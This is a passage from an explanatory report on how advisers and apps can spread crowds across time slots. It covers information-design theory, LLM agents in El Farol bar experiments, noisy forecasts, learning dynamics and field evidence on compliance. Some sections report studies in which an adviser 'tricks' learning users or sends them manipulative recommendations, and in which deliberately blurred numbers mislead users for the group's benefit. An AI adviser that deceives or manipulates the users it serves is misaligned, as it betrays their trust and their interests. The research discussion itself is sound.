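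Even without such a rival, advisers who care only about their own members will withhold less information. Suppose the crowd divides equally between *k* apps that all know the state. Each app takes the other apps' loads as given and chooses the rule that is best for its own members, among those they will obey. In this constructed example's equilibrium, the off-peak share on good days and the peak share on bad days add up to 1/(*k* + 1).

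| Number of apps | Peak share, good day (%) | Peak share, bad day (%) | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 15 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 79 | 4 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 92 | 1 | 0.962 |

Crowding at the peak on bad days acts as a deterrent, but each app does better if other apps' members do the crowding. As the number of apps grows, fewer people therefore go to the peak on those days, and each app must send more of its members there on good days to keep them following its recommendations. With two apps, the saving is about 90 per cent of what one app achieves, but with ten it is only 37 per cent. With very many apps, the result approaches that of full disclosure.

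Advisers may also differ in which options they tell people about. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) proves that, on one class of road layouts, drivers who learn of extra roads never end up worse off once everyone has adjusted. That class includes parallel roads, so the result carries over to separate time slots. An app that tells its members about a little-known late opening can't hurt those members, but it can hurt the people who were already using that slot.

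### AI assistants in crowding games

An AI assistant that picks a time for one person advises only that person. If many people use assistants built on the same model, the assistants may reason alike and choose the same slot. In an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, 96 per cent of identical agents did so after one kind of broadcast. Other experiments put language-model agents into versions of the El Farol bar game.

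*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* reports 43 runs with three or four agents and room for one or two. The agents knew the capacity and saw attendance over the last five to ten rounds, but they couldn't communicate. An agent scored a point by going when there was room or by staying away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 per cent, and agents that tossed fair coins would have done so in 31.25 per cent.

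Coin tossing is a demanding standard here because it isn't an equilibrium under these scores. An agent who expects the other three to toss coins does better by always going. If all four go with the same probability, going and staying are equally good only when that probability is about 0.65, which overloads the system in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to what self-interested players would do without coordination, and only the larger ones were clearly worse. The earlier El Farol lottery, with two invitations a round, would avoid overload.

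The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain, because the runs differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the agents randomised. Either difference could explain part of the gap. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three larger models with one place, the overload rate was 25 per cent when all the agents were told to be cautious, 81 per cent when they were told to follow trends and 89 per cent when they were told to be optimistic.

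Overload could be low even when the agents shared places poorly. Across all the runs, about a quarter of the 154 agents rarely asked for a place, and their longest stretch without getting one averaged 73.5 rounds. No group settled into asking at a steady rate that matched the capacity.

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) let agents talk to each other. According to the summary in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, its 20 agents formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity. Conversation therefore didn't fully solve the problem, but the agents avoided the extreme crowding seen in some of the groups whose agents didn't communicate.

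How much assistants can see of each other's choices may also matter. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of one small open model play six games for 20 rounds each. One was the El Farol game, with room for seven. Every agent saw a summary of the last round. The researchers also added links that let an agent see what a particular other agent had done, and varied the number of links from none to 90, at which point every agent could see all the others' past choices.

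In El Farol, the group's total payoff tended to fall as the number of links grew, though not steadily. With 40 links, the worst layout was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. In El Farol and two games about contributing to a common pool, the group's payoff was between 13 and 33 per cent lower with this layout than with the best one. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settles into its own poor patterns of choices because its members see too little of the whole group. Two assistant companies that each learn mainly from their own customers' choices would resemble this layout only loosely. The evidence comes from a single small model and one crowding game, and the four layouts differed in several ways at once.

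These experiments suggest that an assistant shouldn't rely on its model to be unpredictable, though none of them tested private times from rival advisers. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* found that flipping the model's final decision 15 per cent of the time kept the agents' choices more random than raising the variability of the text the model generates. An assistant for one client could go further by having the model work out the odds for each slot and letting a random number generator choose.

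## Repeated advice, learning and deliberately vague forecasts

People who choose a time every morning usually adjust to how yesterday went rather than working out an equilibrium. An adviser who reports yesterday's waits encourages this habit, and if enough users react, the crowd moves from one slot to the other and back.

### How a report starts a swing

In the earlier example, 100 users choose between two identical slots, and a slot with *n* users has a wait of 20 + 0.8*n* minutes. Suppose 55 users chose A yesterday and 45 chose B, so the waits were 64 and 56 minutes. The adviser publishes both figures, and some users of the slower slot move to the faster one. The table shows how many users then choose A each day, depending on how many move per minute of reported difference.

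| Day | Users in A if 0.5 move per minute | Users in A if 1 moves per minute | Users in A if 1.5 move per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 51 | 47 | 43 |
| 3 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| 4 | 50 | 49 | 36 |
| 5 | 50 | 51 | 70 |
| 6 | 50 | 49 | 22 |
| 7 | 50 | 51 | 89 |
| 8 | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| 9 | 50 | 51 | 100 |

Each person who moves changes the difference in waiting time between the slots by 1.6 minutes. If more than 1.25 people move for each minute of difference, they leave a bigger difference in the other direction. If users react to the waits from two days ago, the swings start to grow when only about 0.6 people move for each minute of difference.

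Crowding can swing between two slots even when only some users follow the report of yesterday's crowding. If 40 users always go to yesterday's quieter slot and the other 60 divide evenly, the split alternates between 70:30 and 30:70. The 40 who follow the report wait 76 minutes every day, while the others wait 60 minutes on average.

### A different blurred number for each user

Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2018), in *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control*, propose making the report less precise. In their first scheme, the adviser adds random noise to yesterday's cost for each option, separately for each user, and sends the result privately. Users pick the option with the lower number. The noise averages zero, so the numbers are right on average, but users get different rankings and no longer all move together.

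The example has 40 users and two unequal options. The social cost is lowest, at about 1.21, when a fifth of users choose option A. In simulations, the right amount of noise kept the average cost close to that minimum. Ordinary choice would lead to the Wardrop equilibrium, where about 8 per cent of users choose A and everyone's cost is 1.28. The noise lowered the average cost by misleading people. At the best split, A costs 1.40 and B costs 1.16, and users choose A because the numbers they receive wrongly show it as the better option. Anyone who ignored the numbers and always chose B would be better off.

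The noise must be large if waits rise steeply with crowding. In the 100-user example, small swings die out only if the noise in the difference between a user's two numbers has a standard deviation above 64 minutes. With a standard deviation of 80 minutes, the average wait is about 61.1 minutes, slightly worse than the 60.4 minutes when users choose by coin toss. So when the slots are identical, adding noise to the numbers helps only because it makes users choose almost as if by coin toss.

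Mareček and colleagues also prove that each user's probability of choosing A converges over time, but the loads can keep swinging, as they did in their simulations when there was little noise. The probability can settle because nobody can predict which way the crowd will be swinging on a distant day.

### One range for everybody

In the second scheme, everyone sees the same message, so it would also work on a public sign. For each option, the adviser publishes a range of fixed width that is shifted at random but always contains yesterday's true cost. Users differ in how they read it. Someone with optimism λ, a number from 0 to 1, gives each option the score

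λ × (bottom of the range) + (1 − λ) × (top of the range)

and picks the lower score. A complete optimist looks only at the bottom of each range, and a complete pessimist only at the top.

Suppose both options cost 1 yesterday, and the adviser publishes 0.5 to 1.5 for A and 0.8 to 1.3 for B. The optimist compares 0.5 with 0.8 and picks A, while the pessimist compares 1.5 with 1.3 and picks B. The scores are equal at λ = 0.4, so if users' values of λ were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 60 per cent would choose A.

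The ranges must have different widths. If they are equally wide, λ adds the same amount to both scores and everyone picks the range with the lower midpoint, just as they would with single numbers. Given forecasts of "50 to 70 minutes" for one slot and "45 to 65" for the other, this whole crowd would choose the second.

Mareček and colleagues derive a formula for the expected social cost on the next day, assuming today's split is the best one. An adviser can use it to compare range widths. For the longer run, they rely on simulations. Swings remained severe with narrow ranges, while wider ranges showed "hints of convergence". The swings would be hard to stop in the 100-user example. If users were spread evenly over λ and the midpoints were accurate, one range would have to be more than 160 minutes wider than the other, although nobody ever waits longer than 100 minutes.

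Both schemes assume that users follow a fixed rule without considering how others will respond. Mareček and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because users have little other information and conditions may change quickly. But someone who understood how the crowd reads ranges could predict which slot would fill up and choose the other. If many people did that, the calculated range widths would no longer produce the intended split. The adviser must also know the mix of users, which it could estimate from past behaviour.

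### Ranges taken from past days

The same researchers' later method, *r*-extreme signalling, uses no random numbers. For each slot, the adviser publishes the lowest and highest cost over the last *r* days. Users can check the range against the record, and Mareček and colleagues suggest that the public may find this easier to accept than deliberate randomness. (A later section considers whether vague forecasts are honest.)

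The 100-user example shows why a long memory helps. After the 55:45 split on day 1, each range is a single number, and everyone goes to B on day 2. On day 3 the ranges are 20 to 64 minutes for A and 56 to 100 for B, so everyone goes to A. By day 4 both slots have had a wait of 20 minutes and a wait of 100, so their ranges are identical and users have no reason to prefer either one. If they choose at random, as the model assumes, the crowd divides almost evenly.

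The even days last until the first extreme day drops out of the record. The ranges then differ again, and the crowd makes two more full swings before it settles.

| Days in the record | Average wait over a full cycle (min) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 73.6 |
| 10 | 67.6 |
| 20 | 64.2 |
| All past days | 60.4, after the first few days |

The method works here because the ranges stop giving users useful information. Differences in optimism have no effect, because on days when the ranges differ, optimists and pessimists prefer the same slot. If the slots were unequal, the ranges would usually have different widths, and optimism would affect which slot users prefer.

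Mareček and colleagues prove that the loads converge in distribution if the adviser uses the whole record. The proof assumes that costs respond weakly enough to crowding and that the mix of optimists and pessimists is drawn independently each day. It doesn't cover a fixed record of 10 or 20 days, which they tested by simulation.

One test used a small road network with two competing routes. Traffic oscillated when drivers saw the latest travel time or the average of all past ones, and the oscillations shrank as the record grew from 5 periods to 20. The other test used a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 360,600 trips and 76 road segments. Ranges gave a lower social cost than single numbers, but only when the researchers capped each road's travel time at its value at full capacity and counted the excess traffic separately. Without the cap, the results were mixed and a record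 of only two periods seemed to work best. This weakens the case for a long record, because the cap removes much of the penalty for severe crowding, which the ranges are meant to prevent.

Mareček and colleagues mention time slots for electricity use as a possible application. Their model should also apply to any separate slots that start each day without a queue. They do not establish how people actually respond to ranges.

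### Following advice less after bad experiences

Blurred reports change what users know about the previous day. When an adviser suggests times instead, users may stop following the advice after a few bad days. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling*, model this for parallel roads whose conditions vary independently from day to day.

Each day, the adviser privately recommends a road to each adopter, using a fixed rule. Afterwards everyone learns the day's conditions and the delay on every road. With two options, the steps are:

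1. Each adopter subtracts the cost of the other option from the cost of the recommended one. A positive result means that the recommendation was bad.
2. The adopters' results are combined into one figure for the day, much as a review site such as Yelp combines ratings.
3. The average of these figures over all days so far is the crowd's regret.
4. The next day, a share of adopters proportional to the regret does the opposite of what the adviser recommends. If the regret is zero or negative, everyone obeys.

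Zhu and Savla prove that if the rule meets the obedience constraint, disobedience almost surely dies out and the loads converge to the recommended pattern. The result allows for non-adopters, who choose the best road based on their forecast of how many adopters will disobey. It covers delays that are polynomial functions of traffic.

If everyone obeys the earlier 70:10 rule, the peak costs 0.7 on good days and 1.1 on bad days, while off-peak always costs 1. On a good day, the 70 per cent told "peak" each do 0.3 better than they would off-peak, and the other 30 per cent do 0.3 worse than they would at the peak. The average difference in cost between following the advice and choosing the other slot is therefore −0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.12. On a bad day, when 10 per cent are told "peak", it is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08. A negative difference means a lower cost, so following the advice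 looks worthwhile for the crowd as a whole, even though every day some users would have done better in the other slot.

Suppose users start out suspicious, with a regret of 0.5 that counts as one day's experience, and the share who disobey is one-third of regret. Averaged over good and bad days, that share falls from 17 per cent on the first day to 6, 2 and 1 per cent on the next three, and to roughly zero on the fifth. Disobedience speeds up the decline, because people who wrongly switch to a slot make it more crowded, and the advice they ignored then looks better.

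The converse doesn't hold, because users in the regret model may keep following advice that breaks the obedience constraint. This happens in the first peak example when the advice splits users evenly, so that the peak costs 0.5 and off-peak costs 1 every day. Half the users find that they did 0.5 better than they would have in the other slot, and half find that they did 0.5 worse. These differences cancel, so regret is zero and everyone keeps following the advice.

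This happens because users compare the advice only with doing the opposite every time. Someone who compared it with always going at the peak would see that switching could cut their average cost from 0.75 to 0.5. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed a stricter rule, regret matching, in which people keep a separate score for each swap of one choice for another. Zhu and Savla point out that their version drops this distinction so that users' experiences are easy to combine. Their theorem is therefore a reason to expect obedient advice to last, but a good overall rating doesn't prove that advice is obedient.

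### Steering learners past the equilibrium

Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, try to exploit the way users learn. They use the Braess network, a standard example from traffic theory with three routes: "up", "down" and a shortcut called "cross". In equilibrium everyone takes the shortcut, and the travel time is 2. If half went up and half went down, everyone's travel time would be 1.5, but the shortcut would then take only 1, so each user would be tempted to switch to it. The routes share roads, so they aren't equivalent to separate slots, but the peak example has the same problem, and its equilibrium is also worse than the best possible outcome by a ratio of 4 to 3.

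The simulated users are Q-learners, which are simple learning programs. Each keeps an estimate of how good every route is, usually takes the route with the best estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and then updates the estimate for the route it took. Here each learner keeps a separate set of estimates for every signal the adviser might send. The signals need not name routes and could be colours instead.

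The adviser knows all the estimates, so it can choose which set a learner will consult. If a learner thinks "up" is best after a blue signal and "cross" is best after a red one, the adviser can send blue to get the learner to go up. If a learner prefers the shortcut whatever the signal, the adviser sends the signal whose estimate for the shortcut will fall most after the trip. The researchers describe this as "tricking" learners into believing that the shortcut is worse than it is.

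More signals help because the adviser needs only one that leads the learner to the right route. If each signal independently had a 5 per cent chance of leading a given learner there, an adviser with three signals would have no suitable one 86 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for an adviser with 93.

Carissimo and colleagues simulated between 100 and 900 learners over 10,000 rounds. With 93 signals, the cost came very close to 1.5, but with three, the adviser did about as well as no adviser. Random signals were worse than none. Sending each learner the same signal every day changed nothing, since the learner then always consulted the same estimates. This kind of steering therefore needs an adviser who keeps changing the signals in response to what users currently believe.

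### Which assumption changes

The theorem on known conditions rules out this result for a large rational crowd. The network has a convex potential, so randomised suggestions that users have reason to follow cannot bring the cost below 2. Koessler and colleagues extend the theorem to learning. If, in the long run, no user could have had a lower average cost by taking the same route every day, the average cost converges to the equilibrium cost, however users chose their routes.

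Steering can therefore beat the equilibrium only if users keep making a mistake they could correct. At the steered outcome, each user's average cost is 1.5, but a user who always took the shortcut would have a cost of 1. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that recommendations can't steer learners without lasting regret, and Koessler and colleagues' result supports this for large crowds and known conditions.

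Q-learners miss the saving because they update only their estimate for the route they take, so a bad estimate of the shortcut can last a long time if they seldom try it. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, ran 100 Q-learners on the same network with no adviser. The average travel time moved in cycles, dropping suddenly towards 1.5 and climbing back towards 2, so the learners did better than the equilibrium on average. The gain shrank when they also learned about the routes they had not taken. When they learned about those routes as quickly as about their own, the cycles could disappear and the average travel time returned to the equilibrium level.

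Many real users have that information, because a live map or a page of yesterday's waits shows them the slots they didn't choose. The regret model assumes that everyone sees such a report. An adviser could steer people past the equilibrium only if they didn't look at these reports.

### Whether users would stay

Everyone is better off under successful steering than in the equilibrium, so users might want the scheme to continue, but each would still gain by quietly leaving it. Carissimo and colleagues found the same conflict over learning speed in their experiments without an adviser. The group did best when all the learners gave a new experience a weight of about 0.6 against their old estimate. But when the other 99 did this, a single learner did better with a weight of about 0.01, which bases its estimates on a much longer history. No common learning speed was stable, because some learner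 always gained by choosing a different one.

Steering also gave users reason to distrust the adviser. When the signals named routes, Carissimo and colleagues called a recommendation aligned if the learner's own estimates led it to take the named route, and manipulative if the adviser knew they would lead it to take a different one. The version with the lowest cost often sent manipulative recommendations. A version that sent aligned ones whenever it could lowered the cost less. Even the best results depend on an adviser who can read every user's beliefs, and the researchers say their model doesn't apply directly to people.

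They also tried a more modest task, with two identical routes where an even split is both the equilibrium and the best outcome. All 100 learners started with the same estimates, so without useful signals they swung together from one route to the other. To stop this, the adviser first told everyone "down", but because of how the program broke ties, nearly all went up and found it crowded. They then lowered their estimate of the up route, but only for days when they heard "down". In the second round, the adviser told half of them "up" and half "down", and each half went where it was told. Repeating those messages every day kept the split even. Learners who later found out how the adviser had done this would have had no reason to switch, because the other route was no faster.

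## Evidence on whether people follow the times they are given

People may not follow advice even when it meets the obedience constraint. Most of the direct evidence comes from laboratory games that students played for small sums. The students usually followed suggestions more often than chance would predict, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of suggestion.

### Private suggestions in two-player games

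In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) used a version of Aumann's game in which two people each hold back or push ahead. If both hold back, they score 7 each. If only one pushes ahead, that person scores 9 and the other 3. If both push ahead, they score nothing. The 192 participants played 40 rounds against changing opponents. In 20 of those rounds, a computer drew a pair of suggestions from a lottery whose odds everyone knew, and showed each person only their own. The instructions said that following the suggestions was optional.

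Each participant received suggestions from one of four lotteries:

- "Good" gives equal chances to the three outcomes in which the two people don't both push ahead.
- "Coin toss" picks one person to push ahead and tells the other to hold back.
- "Bad" does the same 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tells both to push ahead.
- "Tempting" tells both to hold back 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one to push ahead.

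All except "tempting" are correlated equilibria. "Tempting" would give players the most points if everyone complied, but someone told to hold back can expect 8 points from pushing ahead and only 6.6 from complying.

In the table, "followed by chance" is the share of suggestions people would have matched if they had ignored them and randomised as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

| Lottery | Points each if everyone obeys | Suggestions followed (%) | Followed by chance (%) | Points actually earned |
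|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73 | 53 | 5.44 |
| Coin toss | 6.00 | 67 | 50 | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54 | 48 | 5.18 |
| Tempting | 6.80 | 60 | 58 | 5.35 |

Participants seem to have learned which suggestions were worth following. In the last five rounds, they followed 76 per cent of suggestions from the good lottery but only 51 per cent of those from the tempting one. The theory predicts fairly well which advice will fail. But the bad lottery also meets the obedience constraint, and people largely ignored it, perhaps because they could expect 5.4 points by randomising separately. An adviser needs a rule that users have reason to obey and that leaves them better off than they would be without an adviser.

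Even the good lottery hardly raised average earnings, from 5.39 points in rounds without suggestions to 5.44, because both members of a pair followed its suggestions only 53 per cent of the time. Given how often other people complied, ignoring one of these suggestions lowered a participant's earnings by 0.5 to 0.7 points on average. But a point was worth a dollar and only one round in 20 counted towards pay, so each act of disobedience cost only about 3 cents.

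Cason and Sharma's earlier paper, *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007), studied why people disobey. It used a similar game with different payoffs, and Duffy and Feltovich estimate that people followed recommendations roughly 80 per cent of the time in the basic version. Some participants then played against computer programs that always obeyed. This got people to play the correlated equilibrium, even when another person received the program's earnings. Cason and Sharma concluded that people had disobeyed because they were unsure what their opponent would do, not because they cared how much the opponent earned.

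Their lottery was sensitive to such doubts. Someone told to hold back had an expected payoff of 21 whether they complied or pushed ahead, provided that the other person obeyed. Even a slight suspicion that the other person might hold back when told to push ahead made disobeying the better choice. The 70:10 rule leaves people who are told "off-peak" in the same position, which is another reason for an adviser to build in a margin.

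### Announcements that both players can see

People comply much more when they also learn from a suggestion what the other person was told and both get nothing if they clash. In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) had 214 students in Hong Kong play a game with two good outcomes. One gave the first player 9 and the second 3, and the other reversed these payoffs. Both players got nothing if they failed to settle on the same outcome.

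Before each of 60 rounds, a computer tossed a fair coin and announced the result to both players. Some pairs saw "X" or "Y", which were also the names of the two actions. Others saw "@" or "#", which had no obvious meaning, and a third group saw no announcement. The researchers never suggested that players act on the announcements.

| Announcement | Pairs that coordinated, random partners (%) | Same, last ten rounds (%) | Pairs that coordinated, fixed partners (%) |
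|---|---|---|---|
| Name of an action | 91 | 99 | 86 |
| Meaningless symbol | 58 | 67 | 91 |
| None | 55 | 60 | 87 |

Four of the nine groups with changing partners never agreed on what the symbols meant, although in theory symbols should work as well as names if everyone reads them the same way. An app should therefore state the time it suggests, because a colour or score that users must learn to interpret could lose most of the benefit, at least among strangers.

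Pairs who stayed together for all 60 rounds coordinated well even without an announcement. Most of them took turns getting the better outcome, and two of the eight pairs who saw symbols ignored them and also took turns. Two neighbours who share a charger may not need an adviser, since they can alternate, but strangers on a commuter line have no shared history to rely on.

### When one suggested option is much worse

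*Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) describes the laboratory game closest to a choice of time slots. Two people each choose A or B and get nothing if they choose the same one, as if each slot had a single place. If they choose differently, the person who chose A gets more. A computer randomly tells one person to choose A and the other to choose B, and both know this.

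The researchers varied the payoffs, in Turkish lira, among 288 participants in Istanbul. Each participant played only one version of the game.

| Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Followed when told "A" (%) | Followed when told "B" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 92 | 84 |
| 13 | 7 | 87 | 79 |
| 10 | 4 | 94 | 67 |
| 7 | 1 | 91 | 58 |
| 10 | 1 | 87 | 47 |
| 13 | 1 | 92 | 41 |

In every version, someone told to choose B should comply if they care only about their own payoff and expect the other person to comply. Yet when B paid 1 and A paid 13, most people refused B. Anbarcı and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of getting less than the other person. Someone who dislikes this enough will give up 1 lira to stop their partner from getting 13. Refusing becomes more attractive as the gap between the payoffs widens or the payoff from B falls.

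Self-interest can explain part of the result too. In the 13-and-1 game, about 8 per cent of people told "A" chose B instead, so someone told "B" could expect about 1.08 lira from choosing A, compared with 0.92 from complying. Choosing A also had the higher expected payoff for people told "B" in the 10-and-1 game. But in a later stage, where one member of each pair could decide whether to ask for suggestions, 98 per cent of people told "A" in the 10-and-1 game chose A. Half of those told "B" still refused to comply, although refusing now cost them money on average.

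People were also usually more likely to follow a suggestion if following the previous one had paid off, or would have paid off had they followed it. The difference reached 30 percentage points among those told "B". By contrast, Anbarcı and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurz and colleagues (2017) in which giving one player a better chance of the favourable suggestion made little difference to compliance. In these experiments, people reacted more to the slot they had just been given than to the odds of the draw.

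They also cite Bone and colleagues (2013), who found that suggestions work less well when players could earn more in total by cooperating but the adviser never recommends it. That may be why a third of the suggestions from Duffy and Feltovich's coin toss failed, even though each player could tell what the other had heard. The two players would have scored a total of 14 points if both had held back, but the coin toss offered only 12.

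For an adviser, it matters whether people disobey in both directions or only in one. The exact draw described earlier sends 50 of 100 users to each slot, for an average wait of 60 minutes. If 27 per cent of each group switch slots, as with the good lottery, most of the switches cancel out and the average wait is 60.3 minutes. If users instead behave as in the 13-and-1 game, about 75 of them end up in the better slot and the average rises to nearly 71 minutes. With the compliance rates from the 10-and-7 game, the average is only 60.4 minutes.

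A real crowd would correct some of that imbalance as people discovered how busy the better slot had become. Two-player games also exaggerate one person's effect on others. A single clash in the laboratory can leave both players with nothing, while one extra person at a clinic adds a minute or so to other people's waits. Users of a timing app may therefore worry less about whether everyone else follows the recommendations, but they may also see less harm in going when they like.

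### A hundred rounds with a route adviser

In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, Zhu and Savla (2022) tested students one at a time, using a program to simulate the rest of the traffic. In each of 100 rounds, the student chose among three routes on a computer. The screen showed how long each route would take under five possible sets of conditions, but not which set applied in that round. It also showed a recommended route and a rating out of 5 based on earlier participants' opinions of the advice.

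The recommendations came from a rule that met the obedience constraint. In theory, the rule would cut average travel time by about 13 per cent compared with drivers knowing only the odds. After choosing a route, participants saw the actual times on all three routes and reviewed the recommendation. Their reviews fed into the next rating.

The 33 participants in the analysis followed about 87 per cent of the recommendations. Random choices would have matched the recommendation a third of the time. The rating started at 2.5 for each person, and in the later sessions it rose to about 4.67 by the end. A line fitted to the data gives an estimate of 91 per cent of recommendations followed at that rating.

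However, the researchers had told participants before the experiment to make their likelihood of following the advice proportional to the rating, so participants did not decide for themselves how far to trust the advice. At a rating of 4.67 out of 5, this meant following it 93 per cent of the time, which is about the observed rate.

The payment scheme also encouraged people to follow the recommendations. Participants received $10 for turning up and up to $10 more, depending on how closely their responses to recommendations resembled those of earlier participants. They earned nothing extra for a quick journey. Once the first few people had mostly followed the advice, later participants could earn more by following it too, whether or not it was good.

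The ratings may also have been too high. The review slider started at 5, and 24 of the 33 participants gave a 5 in at least half of their rounds. The experiment was meant to test a regret model in which bad recommendations make people less willing to follow later ones. People followed recommendations more when the rating was higher, which supports the last step of the model well. The link between time lost and the rating was much weaker. Zhu and Savla found no good fit across all 3,300 rounds, and only a moderate one after dropping more than half of the data.

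The 87 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with an ordinary app. A repeat experiment would be more informative if it paid people for short journeys and let them decide how to use the rating. The researchers suggest dropping the explicit instructions and randomising the slider's starting point.

### Forecasts without a suggested time

A field experiment in Yatsugatake, a tourist area in Japan, tested whether information alone would make people change when they travel. Visitors driving home towards Tokyo often get stuck in the same expressway queues. Researchers used a mobile app to show them short-term congestion forecasts, hoping that some would leave later. The results suggest that about 40 per cent of tourists with cars would make an extra stop if the road home was congested and they had seen the forecast.

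That is a large response to a message that doesn't tell anyone when to go. But tourists on their way home are unusually flexible, whereas a commuter with a nine o'clock shift can't delay the trip by stopping for lunch. A response this large can also cause problems if everyone sees the same forecast. In the earlier two-slot example, the same share of users reacting to one report was enough to keep the crowd swinging between slots. The forecast would spread traffic only if people stopped for different lengths of time.

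### Programmes that pay people to avoid the peak

Most of the field evidence on timing comes from schemes that reward people for shifting to a different time. The US Federal Highway Administration's compendium *Expanding Traveler Choices through the Use of Incentives* describes several.

| Programme | Reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Zoetermeer, Netherlands | €3 or €7 for each morning peak avoided | Participants made 46 or 61 per cent fewer peak trips by car |
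| Hollandse Brug, a Dutch bridge | €4 for each morning peak avoided | Participants made about 40 per cent fewer peak trips |
| Company buses, Bangalore | Weekly draws for about $10 to $240 | Twice as many commuters arrived before 8:30 a.m. |
| Metropia app, El Paso, Texas | Points towards gift cards | 13 per cent fewer trips in the morning rush hour |
| BART trains, San Francisco | A points game worth about $2 a month on average | Two-thirds of participants shifted their trips at least twice a week |

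FHWA doesn't describe a randomised control group for any of these, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The El Paso figure comes from the company that runs the app. Volunteers are also likely to be the people who can most easily change their hours.

Evidence from El Paso and Zoetermeer helps separate the effect of payment from that of advice. In El Paso, the app already told users how long the trip would take at different departure times. For one month, the company cut the reward for rush-hour trips to 10 points and raised the reward for travelling just before or after to 100. The main change was in the points, so the drop in rush-hour trips is better evidence for the effect of rewards than of information. In Zoetermeer, raising the payment from €3 to €7 increased the reduction in peak trips by 15 percentage points. The first €3 seems to have had a larger effect than the next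 €4, but some of that effect may have come simply from taking part.

Another group in Zoetermeer chose a smartphone with live traffic information instead of cash, and could keep it if they avoided the peak often enough. Because the phone provided both advice and a reward, their effects are hard to separate, and FHWA gives no separate result for the group.

In the four months after BART's rewards stopped, 35 per cent of the peak trips that participants had cut stayed outside the peak hour. The rest of the reduction apparently depended on the rewards, even though these were small. People who hadn't joined most often gave inflexible schedules as the reason. Many participants were comfortable getting to work early but felt they couldn't arrive late. If an adviser treats 7:30 and 9:30 as equally good alternatives to 8:30, many people will therefore probably ignore the later time.

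Flextime Rewards, a programme near Washington, D.C., came closest to an app that suggests times. It started as a pilot in December 2017, warning commuters on four busy corridors about unusual congestion and offering them other departure times. Anyone who changed their trip in response and recorded it earned an entry in a monthly $100 draw. FHWA reports no results for the pilot and mentions no limit on how many people could receive the same alternative time.

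### New peaks and small shares

Giving everyone the same reward can create new crowding. Stanford University ran a scheme called CAPRI from 2012 to 2014 that gave drivers 10 points, worth 10 cents, for entering or leaving campus in the hour before or after the peak. Participants' trips then bunched just outside the peak hours, mostly on the earlier side. With about 3,000 drivers registered, the bunching may have done no harm, but the same response can fill a quiet time when everyone is steered towards it.

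CAPRI also gave each participant a personalised "boost day", on which an off-peak trip earned 30 points instead of 10. Early commuters travelled about one minute earlier on that day than they otherwise did. A small response is unsurprising because the extra reward was only 20 cents, but the result suggests that a personalised reward of this size can't move people from one hour to another.

Even a strong response among participants may barely affect the total load. At the Hollandse Brug, nearly 3,000 people eventually joined the scheme, and they cut their peak trips across the bridge from an average of 2.1 a week each to 1.3. In the first half of the year, this removed about 250 cars from each morning peak, or 1.5 per cent of the traffic. In the second half, after more people had joined, it removed 425. The Dutch transport ministry had wanted to remove between 1,000 and 1,500.

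Only about half of that reduction came from people travelling at other times. Some participants took a different road or form of transport instead. Counting everyone missing from the peak as having moved to a quieter slot would therefore overestimate how many people followed the suggested times.

None of these programmes randomly assigned different suggested times to users and then measured who followed them. The closest field trial, the earlier one with New York school applicants, tested advice without payment. But those pupils were making a single choice of school, not choosing a time every morning.

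Researchers could test time-slot suggestions by giving one group a suggested time, a second the same suggestion with a reward, a third only the reward, and a fourth neither. They would have to assign these treatments to whole clinics, stations or days. If they assigned them to individuals who share a queue, people who switched times would also shorten the control group's wait, and the advice would look less useful than it was.

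### Chargers that delay themselves

People comply with some random times by doing nothing. The random delay that the UK government requires in electric-car charge points takes effect unless the owner or another user overrides it. The maximum delay is 10 minutes by default, but every charge point must support delays of up to 30 minutes and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. In the earlier example of 100 cars, a 30-minute maximum would reduce the average number starting each minute from 10 to about 3.

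The charge point sets a new random delay, to the nearest second, each time charging is about to start or change power. It applies no delay if the car's start time already includes an equivalent random delay, or while the charge point is providing certain services that adjust demand to help the grid.

According to *Regulations*, the official guidance for sellers, the rules cover home and workplace charge points sold in Great Britain since 30 June 2022, but not rapid chargers, public chargers or private second-hand sales. The share of chargers with a random delay therefore grows only as people buy new ones. When owners first use a charger, they choose whether to accept, change or remove the default off-peak charging hours, but the random delay applies automatically.

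The delay is easy to accept because it averages five minutes at the default setting, the car is usually not needed until morning, and cancelling the delay takes more effort than leaving it on. High compliance would therefore be unsurprising, but it would be little evidence of whether people would accept a suggestion to leave for work an hour earlier.

Neither the regulations nor the guidance gives a figure for how often owners cancel the delay. The UK government included a review clause in the regulations, and it would be useful for a review to measure this rate. If 20 of the 100 owners cancelled the delay, 20 cars would start together at 10 p.m. and the other 80 would follow at about eight a minute.

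## Fairness and honesty of giving users different times

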